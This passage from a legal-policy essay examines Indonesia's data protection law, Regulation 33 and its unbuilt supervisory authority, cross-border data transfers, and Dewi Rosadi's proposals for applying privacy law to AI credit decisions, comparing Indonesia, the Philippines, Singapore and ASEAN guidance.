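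A month later, on 19 February, the two governments signed a trade agreement in which Indonesia agreed to recognise the United States as providing adequate data protection under Indonesian law. Greenleaf and Rahman (2026) report in *Indonesian Constitutional Cases Challenge PDP Law* that Indonesian officials insist they promised only to apply that law. The Court had not settled whether such a deal needs a formal finding of adequacy, counts as binding protection by itself, or still leaves companies needing each person's consent. The agreement's wording suggests a finding of adequacy. In that case, an authority that answers to the president would have to assess a country that the president's government has already agreed to approve.

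### Regulation 33 and the missing authority

President Prabowo Subianto signed Regulation 33 on 16 July 2026, but the public received copies only in late August, The Star reported in *New rules likely to unlock cross-border data flows* (2026). The regulation has 225 articles and takes effect six months after promulgation, according to PPC Land's *Data controllers face 2% revenue fines under Indonesia's new data rules*. Companies that break it therefore risk sanctions from 16 January 2027.

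The regulation turns the three grounds of Article 56 into more precise routes, and each of them involves the supervisory authority.

| Route | Condition for the sender | What the authority has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent protection | The destination is on a list of approved countries | Assess countries and publish the list |
| Standard contractual clauses | Sender and recipient adopt official contract terms | Issue the terms |
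| Binding corporate rules | A corporate group adopts rules for transfers among its own companies | Approve the rules before the group uses them |
| Consent | A one-off transfer, about a limited number of people, after a risk assessment and with safeguards | Receive notice of the transfer |

Companies now know what the government expects, but they cannot yet use these routes as the regulation intends. *Indonesia sets detailed data protection rules, but enforcement gaps remain* (Kurniawan, 2026) makes the same point about transfer procedures and adds that the rules on impact assessments also depend on the authority.

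Four Indonesians asked the Constitutional Court to give the government two years to set up the authority and write the rules for its powers. On 17 June 2026 the Court declared their petition inadmissible because its requests contradicted each other. The judges did not decide whether an open-ended delay violates the constitution, so someone could raise the question again in a better-drafted petition.

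The government has made some progress on its own. Earlier in 2026 it had a draft presidential regulation on the authority, described in Rajah & Tann Asia's *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates*. By 4 November the communications ministry had sent the president a final draft and was preparing a task force, according to Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026). The authority still did not exist then, more than four years after parliament passed the law.

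Regulation 33 has filled one of the gaps Rosadi named in 2024, the lack of implementing rules, at least on paper. She had asked for rules clarifying how people obtain a remedy, and the regulation sets out procedures for complaints, investigations and objections. She had also wanted companies to have internal complaint channels and data protection officers. The regulation requires officers to have direct access to senior management and freedom from interference, which should help. But a complaints procedure is of limited use until there is an authority to hear complaints. The gap on government breaches also seems to remain, since lawyers' summaries of the regulation mention no penalties aimed at public agencies.

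It is also unclear how severe the new fines will be. The maximum is 2% of a company's annual revenue, but the authority may reduce a fine to zero (Untari, 2026, *Langgar UU PDP, Perusahaan Bisa Kena Denda hingga 2 Persen Pendapatan*). A weak authority could use this discretion to excuse almost any company, although it must consider the harm, the number of people affected, and the company's cooperation and ability to pay.

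### A lender in Jakarta and a processor in Singapore

Suppose a lender in Jakarta sends its customers' names, incomes and repayment histories to a Singapore company every night, and the company calculates which loans are overdue. The lender is the controller, and the Singapore company is a processor that must follow the lender's instructions. Personal financial data is classed as "specific" data in Indonesia, so the lender should assess the risks before it starts. It needs one legal ground for the transfer and another for the processing itself, which would probably be the loan contracts.

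Equivalent protection is the first ground to check. Singapore's general law and active regulator count in its favour, but its act exempts public agencies and places only a few duties on processors, mainly security, deletion and reporting breaches to the client. The Constitutional Court expects the lender to make this assessment, but under Regulation 33 the authority decides which countries are approved, and it has published no list. The lender might conclude that Singapore qualifies and later find that the authority disagrees.

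A contract is therefore the safer ground for now. The lender can use the version of ASEAN's Model Contractual Clauses written for processors, which limits how the recipient may use the data and so fills a gap in Singapore's rules. The lender should still add terms for Indonesian law. *APPDI Ingatkan Perusahaan Cermati Aturan Transfer Data ke Eropa* (Untari, 2026) reports that APPDI, the data protection practitioners' association, advised companies in October 2026 to do this in their transfer agreements. The contract should require the Singapore company to get written approval before it hires a subcontractor, and to report incidents and answer customers' requests quickly enough for the lender to meet its own 72-hour deadlines.

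Consent is a poor alternative because Regulation 33 allows it only for one-off transfers about a limited number of people, and the lender sends data on all its customers every night. Binding corporate rules would help only if the two companies belonged to the same group, and the rules would need the authority's approval.

Even a good contract leaves several points uncertain. The authority will issue its own standard clauses and may not accept ASEAN's. Rajah & Tann Asia write that the permitted safeguards "may include" the official clauses, so other contracts might qualify, but nobody can yet confirm this. The lender also has to satisfy OJK, the financial regulator, whose rules may require it to keep its main systems in Indonesia or ask permission first. Faisol (2026), in *RUU Satu Data Indonesia Disahkan, Atur Transfer Data ke Luar Negeri*, reported in October that parliament had passed a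 "One Data" bill, which also regulates transfers abroad and may also apply.

If the Singapore company leaks the records, an Indonesian customer can sue in Indonesia, because the PDP Law applies to conduct abroad that harms Indonesians. No Indonesian court had heard such a cross-border case when Penasthika wrote in 2026. A customer who won in Singapore could not enforce the judgment in Indonesia, where courts enforce foreign judgments only on marine salvage and would hear the dispute again. The customer's best option is probably to sue the lender, which is in Jakarta and bears the main responsibility for the data.

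## From data protection law to AI rules

If the lender in Jakarta let a computer program decide who gets a loan, it would still be a data controller with duties under the PDP Law. In her work on artificial intelligence (AI), Rosadi argues that existing statutes cover AI systems that process personal data, and that governments should start by officially explaining how those statutes apply.

### From finance to a general argument

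Rosadi's work on AI began with banks and other financial companies. In *Protection of Data Privacy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Rosadi, Yuniarti and Fauzi (2022) connect privacy with a person's control over their own information. They conclude that Indonesia can best protect privacy by combining comprehensive rules with self-regulation, much as Rosadi had proposed for e-commerce in 2018. Self-regulation suits a fast-changing technology because an industry can revise its own rules faster than parliament can amend a statute.

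Indonesia's financial regulator, OJK, and several other organisations launched a code of ethics for AI for the country's financial technology companies on 24 November 2023, according to AP Law Solution's *Guidelines for Responsible and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Technology Industry*. Because the regulator took part, the code is closer to what Rosadi called co-regulation in 2018 than to pure self-regulation.

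By 2024 Indonesia also had a comprehensive statute, so Rosadi could argue from its text. Her chapter on Indonesia in the review by Chandana and colleagues relies on a circular letter that the communications minister issued in December 2023. The circular treats data processing systems that include AI as "electronic agents", the electronic transactions law's term for automated tools that a person operates. It also classes anyone who processes data with AI as a data controller under the PDP Law, so a lender still has a controller's duties when its software makes the decision.

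Rosadi's argument about the Philippines relies only on the text of the Data Privacy Act, which defines processing as any operation on personal information, from collection to destruction. Running a credit model on customers' records would easily fit that definition.

She returned to finance in the article *Data Governance for Artificial Intelligence Implementation in the Financial Sector* (Damaris, Rosadi and Bratadana, 2025), written with two lawyers from the Jakarta firm Assegaf Hamzah and Partners. They propose five principles for governing the data that AI uses: transparency, accountability, specificity, enforceability and adaptability. They find that Indonesia's rules for the financial sector need improvement on the last three. That finding fits Rosadi's complaints in 2024 that Indonesia lacked a supervisory authority and a detailed account of how its general duties applied to AI.

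### Where AI strains the old principles

In a joint chapter of the 2024 review, the three researchers describe several places where data protection principles do not fit AI well. The poor fit would make an official explanation harder to write.

Purpose limitation lets a controller use data only for the original purpose or a compatible one, but AI developers want large and varied datasets, often for uses nobody had in mind when collecting the data. A bank that recorded repayments to manage its loans may later want to train a credit model on them. Machine learning can also identify people in records that a company had made anonymous, a use of their data well beyond what they agreed to.

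The three researchers point out that a narrow reading of data minimisation, the duty to collect only the data a purpose requires, can make AI less fair. If this reading stops a lender from recording applicants' gender or ethnicity, the lender can hardly check whether its model rejects women or a minority more often.

Consent is weak because people cannot judge what they are agreeing to. They seldom know how an algorithm works or what a company may infer about them, and they often have to accept the terms to get the service. Other legal grounds, such as a loan contract, remove the need for consent but leave people just as uninformed.

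AI also makes personal data harder to distinguish from other data, since a computer can combine harmless-looking datasets until they identify one person. And it can reveal things about people who never gave anyone their data. The three researchers mention that a system may classify members of indigenous populations using information about others in the group.

These difficulties weaken the idea that governments only need to explain existing law. The statutes do not settle whether training a credit model is compatible with managing loans, or whether a lender may collect data on ethnicity to test for bias. Somebody has to make those policy choices. Chandana and colleagues recommend a commission of officials, data protection experts, companies, campaign groups and academics to work out how the law should apply. A commission would make the choices more openly than a ministry drafting a circular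 internally, but with so many interests represented, it could take years to agree.

### A loan refused by an algorithm

Suppose a woman who runs a food stall applies for a loan on her phone. A model scores her income and repayment history and rejects her application within seconds, without any employee looking at it. This is automated decision-making, in which a computer system makes a decision about a person with little or no human involvement. Universitas Gadjah Mada reports that Friderica Widyasari Dewi, an OJK board member, said financial companies use AI to check potential customers for credit approval.

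Her rights would depend on the country:

| | Indonesia | Philippines | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she may learn | Why the lender processes her data, and what data it holds | Beforehand, that an automated system will decide; on request, information about the automated process | Why the lender uses her data, what data it holds and how it has used them |
| What she may contest | A decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal or other significant effects | The automated processing itself, in limited circumstances | Errors in her data, but not the automated decision as such |
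| What she may recover | Compensation for a violation of the law | Damages for harm from inaccurate data or unauthorised use | Damages for loss caused by a breach of the act |

Article 10 of Indonesia's PDP Law gives the loan applicant the clearest right to contest the refusal, but Rosadi found it unclear what remedy would follow a successful objection. The European Union's GDPR is more specific. It bans such decisions with three exceptions, and where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention. The word "solely" also creates a loophole in Article 10. If an employee approves each of the model's refusals with a click, the lender can argue that a person made the decision.

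In the Philippines, the loan applicant would learn more in advance. Controllers must also notify the National Privacy Commission when they use automated decision-making, so the regulator doesn't have to wait for complaints to find out which lenders use it. But a right to object to the processing is of little use to her once the lender has used the model to refuse her.

Singapore's act requires companies to make a reasonable effort to ensure that the personal data they use to make decisions about people is accurate and complete. This helps a loan applicant if the lender has confused her with another customer who defaulted, but not if her data is correct and the lender's model gives too much weight to her neighbourhood.

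The applicant would find it hard to get compensation in any of the three countries. She would have to prove a breach and a loss, and a refused loan causes a clear loss only if the lender would otherwise have approved it. Few applicants could show this without seeing how the model works, and none of the three laws clearly entitles them to a full explanation.

Bias is even harder to prove from one person's data. In *Regulation Formulation of AI Utilization in Indonesia* (2026), on which Rosadi is third of five authors, Basir, Walters and colleagues write that all Indonesian financial technology companies use AI for credit profiling and that the systems tend to reject people from marginalised groups. They cite a literature review of financial risks, which is weak support for a claim about every company. But if the claim is even partly true, a rejected applicant could inspect all her own data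 and find nothing wrong, because the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions.

### What regulators did with her recommendations

Rosadi's main recommendation for Indonesia was an official interpretation of how the PDP Law and the electronic transactions law apply to AI. She suggested that the communications ministry issue it as a follow-up to the 2023 circular. She also wanted the rules implementing the PDP Law to guarantee remedies for faulty automated decisions, and she wanted companies to be required to have internal complaint channels as a condition of their licence.

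Regulation 33's complaints procedures partly meet the request for remedies, but the official interpretation seems to be missing. Basir and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still describe Indonesia's AI rules as non-binding. They list the 2023 circular, guidelines from the education ministry, and a more recent white paper on a national AI roadmap with a concept for ethics guidelines. A second circular would also have been non-binding, but the ministry could have used it to explain to companies how it interpreted the binding statute.

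The financial regulator, OJK, has done more. It launched AI governance guidelines for banks on 29 April 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *AI Governance in the Global South* (2025). The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Governance for Indonesian Banking* (2026) summarises them as covering governance structures, risk management, supervision and audits throughout an AI system's life. In *Indonesia Artificial Intelligence Governance for Banking*, OJK says it expects them to become a minimum benchmark for the sector. They come close to the sector-specific guidance that Damaris and colleagues wanted, but they are for banks, so if the stallholder applied to a lending app that is not a bank, the 2023 code of ethics would be more relevant.

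Rosadi asked the Philippines' National Privacy Commission for a circular listing what AI systems must do to comply with the Data Privacy Act. The Commission issued guidance on this in December 2024, as an advisory on AI systems that process personal data. She also asked for an advisory recognising a right to challenge the results of automated decisions, with a clear procedure and protection against countersuits by the company. She reasoned that many people understand what an automated decision means for them only after it has gone against them. This is a good argument for the right, but an advisory may be too weak a basis for it, because advisories interpret the act and a company could dispute a right that congress never wrote into it.

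### Singapore as a model

Rosadi calls Singapore "a model approach" in the title of her chapter because its Personal Data Protection Commission had already explained how a general privacy act applies when a company develops, buys or uses an AI system. She wanted Indonesia and the Philippines to do the same. One set of guidelines covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, such as a credit model. A separate framework covers generative AI. A company that uses an AI system for its own purposes remains responsible for the personal data under its control, even if another firm built the system.

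Singapore is more useful as a model of regulatory method than of strong data protection. Chandana and colleagues cite a 2022 study by the technology site Comparitech that gave Singapore 2.7 for protecting personal data and the Philippines 2.8, scores that indicate some safeguards but weakened protection. Rosadi writes that companies using AI must notify people and get their consent, but she also describes exceptions that remove much of this duty. One lets a company use personal data internally without consent to improve its efficiency, personalise its products or enhance its services. A lender could probably use this exception to train a credit model on old customers' records.

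She has stronger reservations about the exception for legitimate interests, which covers any lawful interest of a company or another person, including the detection of illegal activity. In a decision about the online grocer RedMart, the Commission held that a company relying on the exception must have a standard process for assessing its reasons and must reduce the risks to individuals. But the company carries out the assessment itself, and Rosadi warns that its standards may be biased and will not put human rights first. Her warning now applies to Indonesia too, because Regulation 33 lets controllers weigh their own legitimate interests against people's rights. The GDPR is stricter here. Chandana and colleagues note that it does not let a company use legitimate interests to justify a fully automated decision with serious effects.

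Rosadi also examined AI Verify, a free software toolkit for testing AI systems against 11 governance principles. Companies run technical tests on their own systems and answer questions about their internal processes. The code is open, so outsiders can inspect it and add tests. She liked this openness, but most contributors were large companies when she wrote. She feared that commercial interests would shape the toolkit while civil society and affected people had little say. She also doubted that technical tests could resolve social and political questions. For example, a test can measure whether a credit model rejects more women than men, but someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. If the people deciding are mainly lenders and software firms, they have a reason to choose a standard their products already meet.

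### ASEAN's guides on AI

ASEAN's digital ministers issued the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in Singapore on 2 February 2024. It is voluntary, like the 2016 and 2018 data frameworks, and covers commercial uses of AI other than generative AI. Drew & Napier's *How the Use of Artificial Intelligence Is Regulated in Southeast Asia* (2026) sets out its seven principles:

- transparency and explainability
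- fairness and equity
- safety and security
- human-centricity, meaning that people should benefit from AI and be safe from its harms
- privacy and data governance
- accountability and integrity
- robustness and reliability

Data protection law provides the content of only one principle, privacy and data governance. Under it, companies should comply with applicable data protection laws, avoid collecting unnecessary data and design systems with privacy in mind. In member states without a general data protection law, such as Cambodia, the duty to comply adds very little.

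The other principles address some of the problems that data protection law handles badly. Under the Guide, companies should regularly test their systems for bias, use diverse training data and keep people accountable for decisions. Testing could expose the pattern of refusals that the stallholder cannot see in her own file. But companies should also collect as little data as possible, and the Guide does not resolve the conflict between this and testing for bias. Its advice on explanations is also weak. If nobody can explain a model's decisions, a company may instead show that the model gives the same result in the same circumstances, which shows a rejected applicant only that the model would reject her again.

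ASEAN added a guide on generative AI in January 2025, and in March 2025 all ten states then in ASEAN adopted a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030. The Roadmap advises governments on making their national AI policies interoperable, so the region is again trying to connect national rules without replacing them. In October 2025, ASEAN set up an AI Safety Network to coordinate safety work. As of July 2026, ASEAN had no guide on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking flights with little supervision, although Singapore had published a framework for them that January.

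National governments have taken different approaches. Vietnam has a separate AI law, in force since March 2026. It classifies systems by risk, so its duties apply whether or not a system uses personal data. Singapore still relies on its privacy act and voluntary frameworks. The Tech for Good Institute's *Translating AI Principles into Practice in Indonesia* describes general AI regulation in Indonesia as still in progress in 2026.

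No known text by Rosadi proposes AI rules for ASEAN as a whole. With Robert Walters of Victoria University, she wrote about AI and cross-border data in *Transnational flow of personal data in home and office devices* (2022), where her name appears as Dewi Rosidi. Basir and colleagues mention in their conclusion that Indonesia's AI governance should be in line with legal harmonisation in ASEAN, but they do not say what the common rules should contain. One can infer from Rosadi's country studies that ASEAN members could start by adopting similar official interpretations of their privacy laws. The inference is reasonable for states that have such laws, and this approach would not require a new treaty.

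### Harms outside data protection law

The main objection to Rosadi's approach is that AI can do harm without misusing personal data. An example appears in a 2025 study by Ratih Mulia Fazriati, Rosadi and Prita Amalia, listed in Garuda, of how online marketplaces use AI to favour their own services, such as Shopee and its courier service SPX. Rival couriers lose business even if the marketplace handles every customer's data correctly. The three authors treat this as a problem of unfair competition and transparency, and compare Indonesian law with the European Union's AI Act and online platform rules.

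In finance, too, privacy is only part of the problem. In *The Algorithmic Alchemy*, a Bank Indonesia working paper, Harun, Kasiyanto and colleagues (2025) give biased algorithms, models that nobody can explain, and unequal treatment as much attention as privacy. Basir and colleagues say the PDP Law does not cover audits of AI, the transparency of automated processes or liability for an AI system's decisions.

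They overstate it once, when they write that nobody can face sanctions for misusing AI in Indonesia, even for violating someone's privacy. Rosadi's 2024 chapter contradicts this, since a company that uses AI on personal data is a controller and the PDP Law provides penalties for controllers. Those penalties exist in law, but the missing authority makes them hard to enforce.

The best reply that Rosadi's work allows is that data protection law is a place to start. She never relied on it alone. In 2024 she named consumer protection law beside the PDP Law as a guardrail for new technology, and her hybrid model allowed for industry codes and sector-specific rules. Starting with data protection is also practical, because most decisions that seriously affect individuals, such as those about loans, jobs or benefits, use personal data. Governments can apply existing law to these decisions while they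 debate a new one. However, this reply doesn't help the couriers, and it gives governments an excuse to postpone the debate.

Basir and colleagues propose a new law that extends the hybrid idea beyond personal data. Uses of AI that could seriously affect people's rights, such as in courts and health care, would face strict binding rules, while low-risk uses would follow technical standards. Companies could test new systems in a "regulatory sandbox", a limited, supervised trial with safeguards, before offering them to everyone. Rosadi has put her name to this broader programme, but as she is one of five authors, the article does not prove that she has given up her earlier emphasis on existing statutes.

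A national body would certify AI systems and audit their algorithms. The article calls this body independent in one passage but places it under the communications ministry in others. A body under the ministry would have to audit the ministry's own AI system. According to the article, the ministry uses this system to find false and harmful content online, and its mistakes may restrict freedom of expression.
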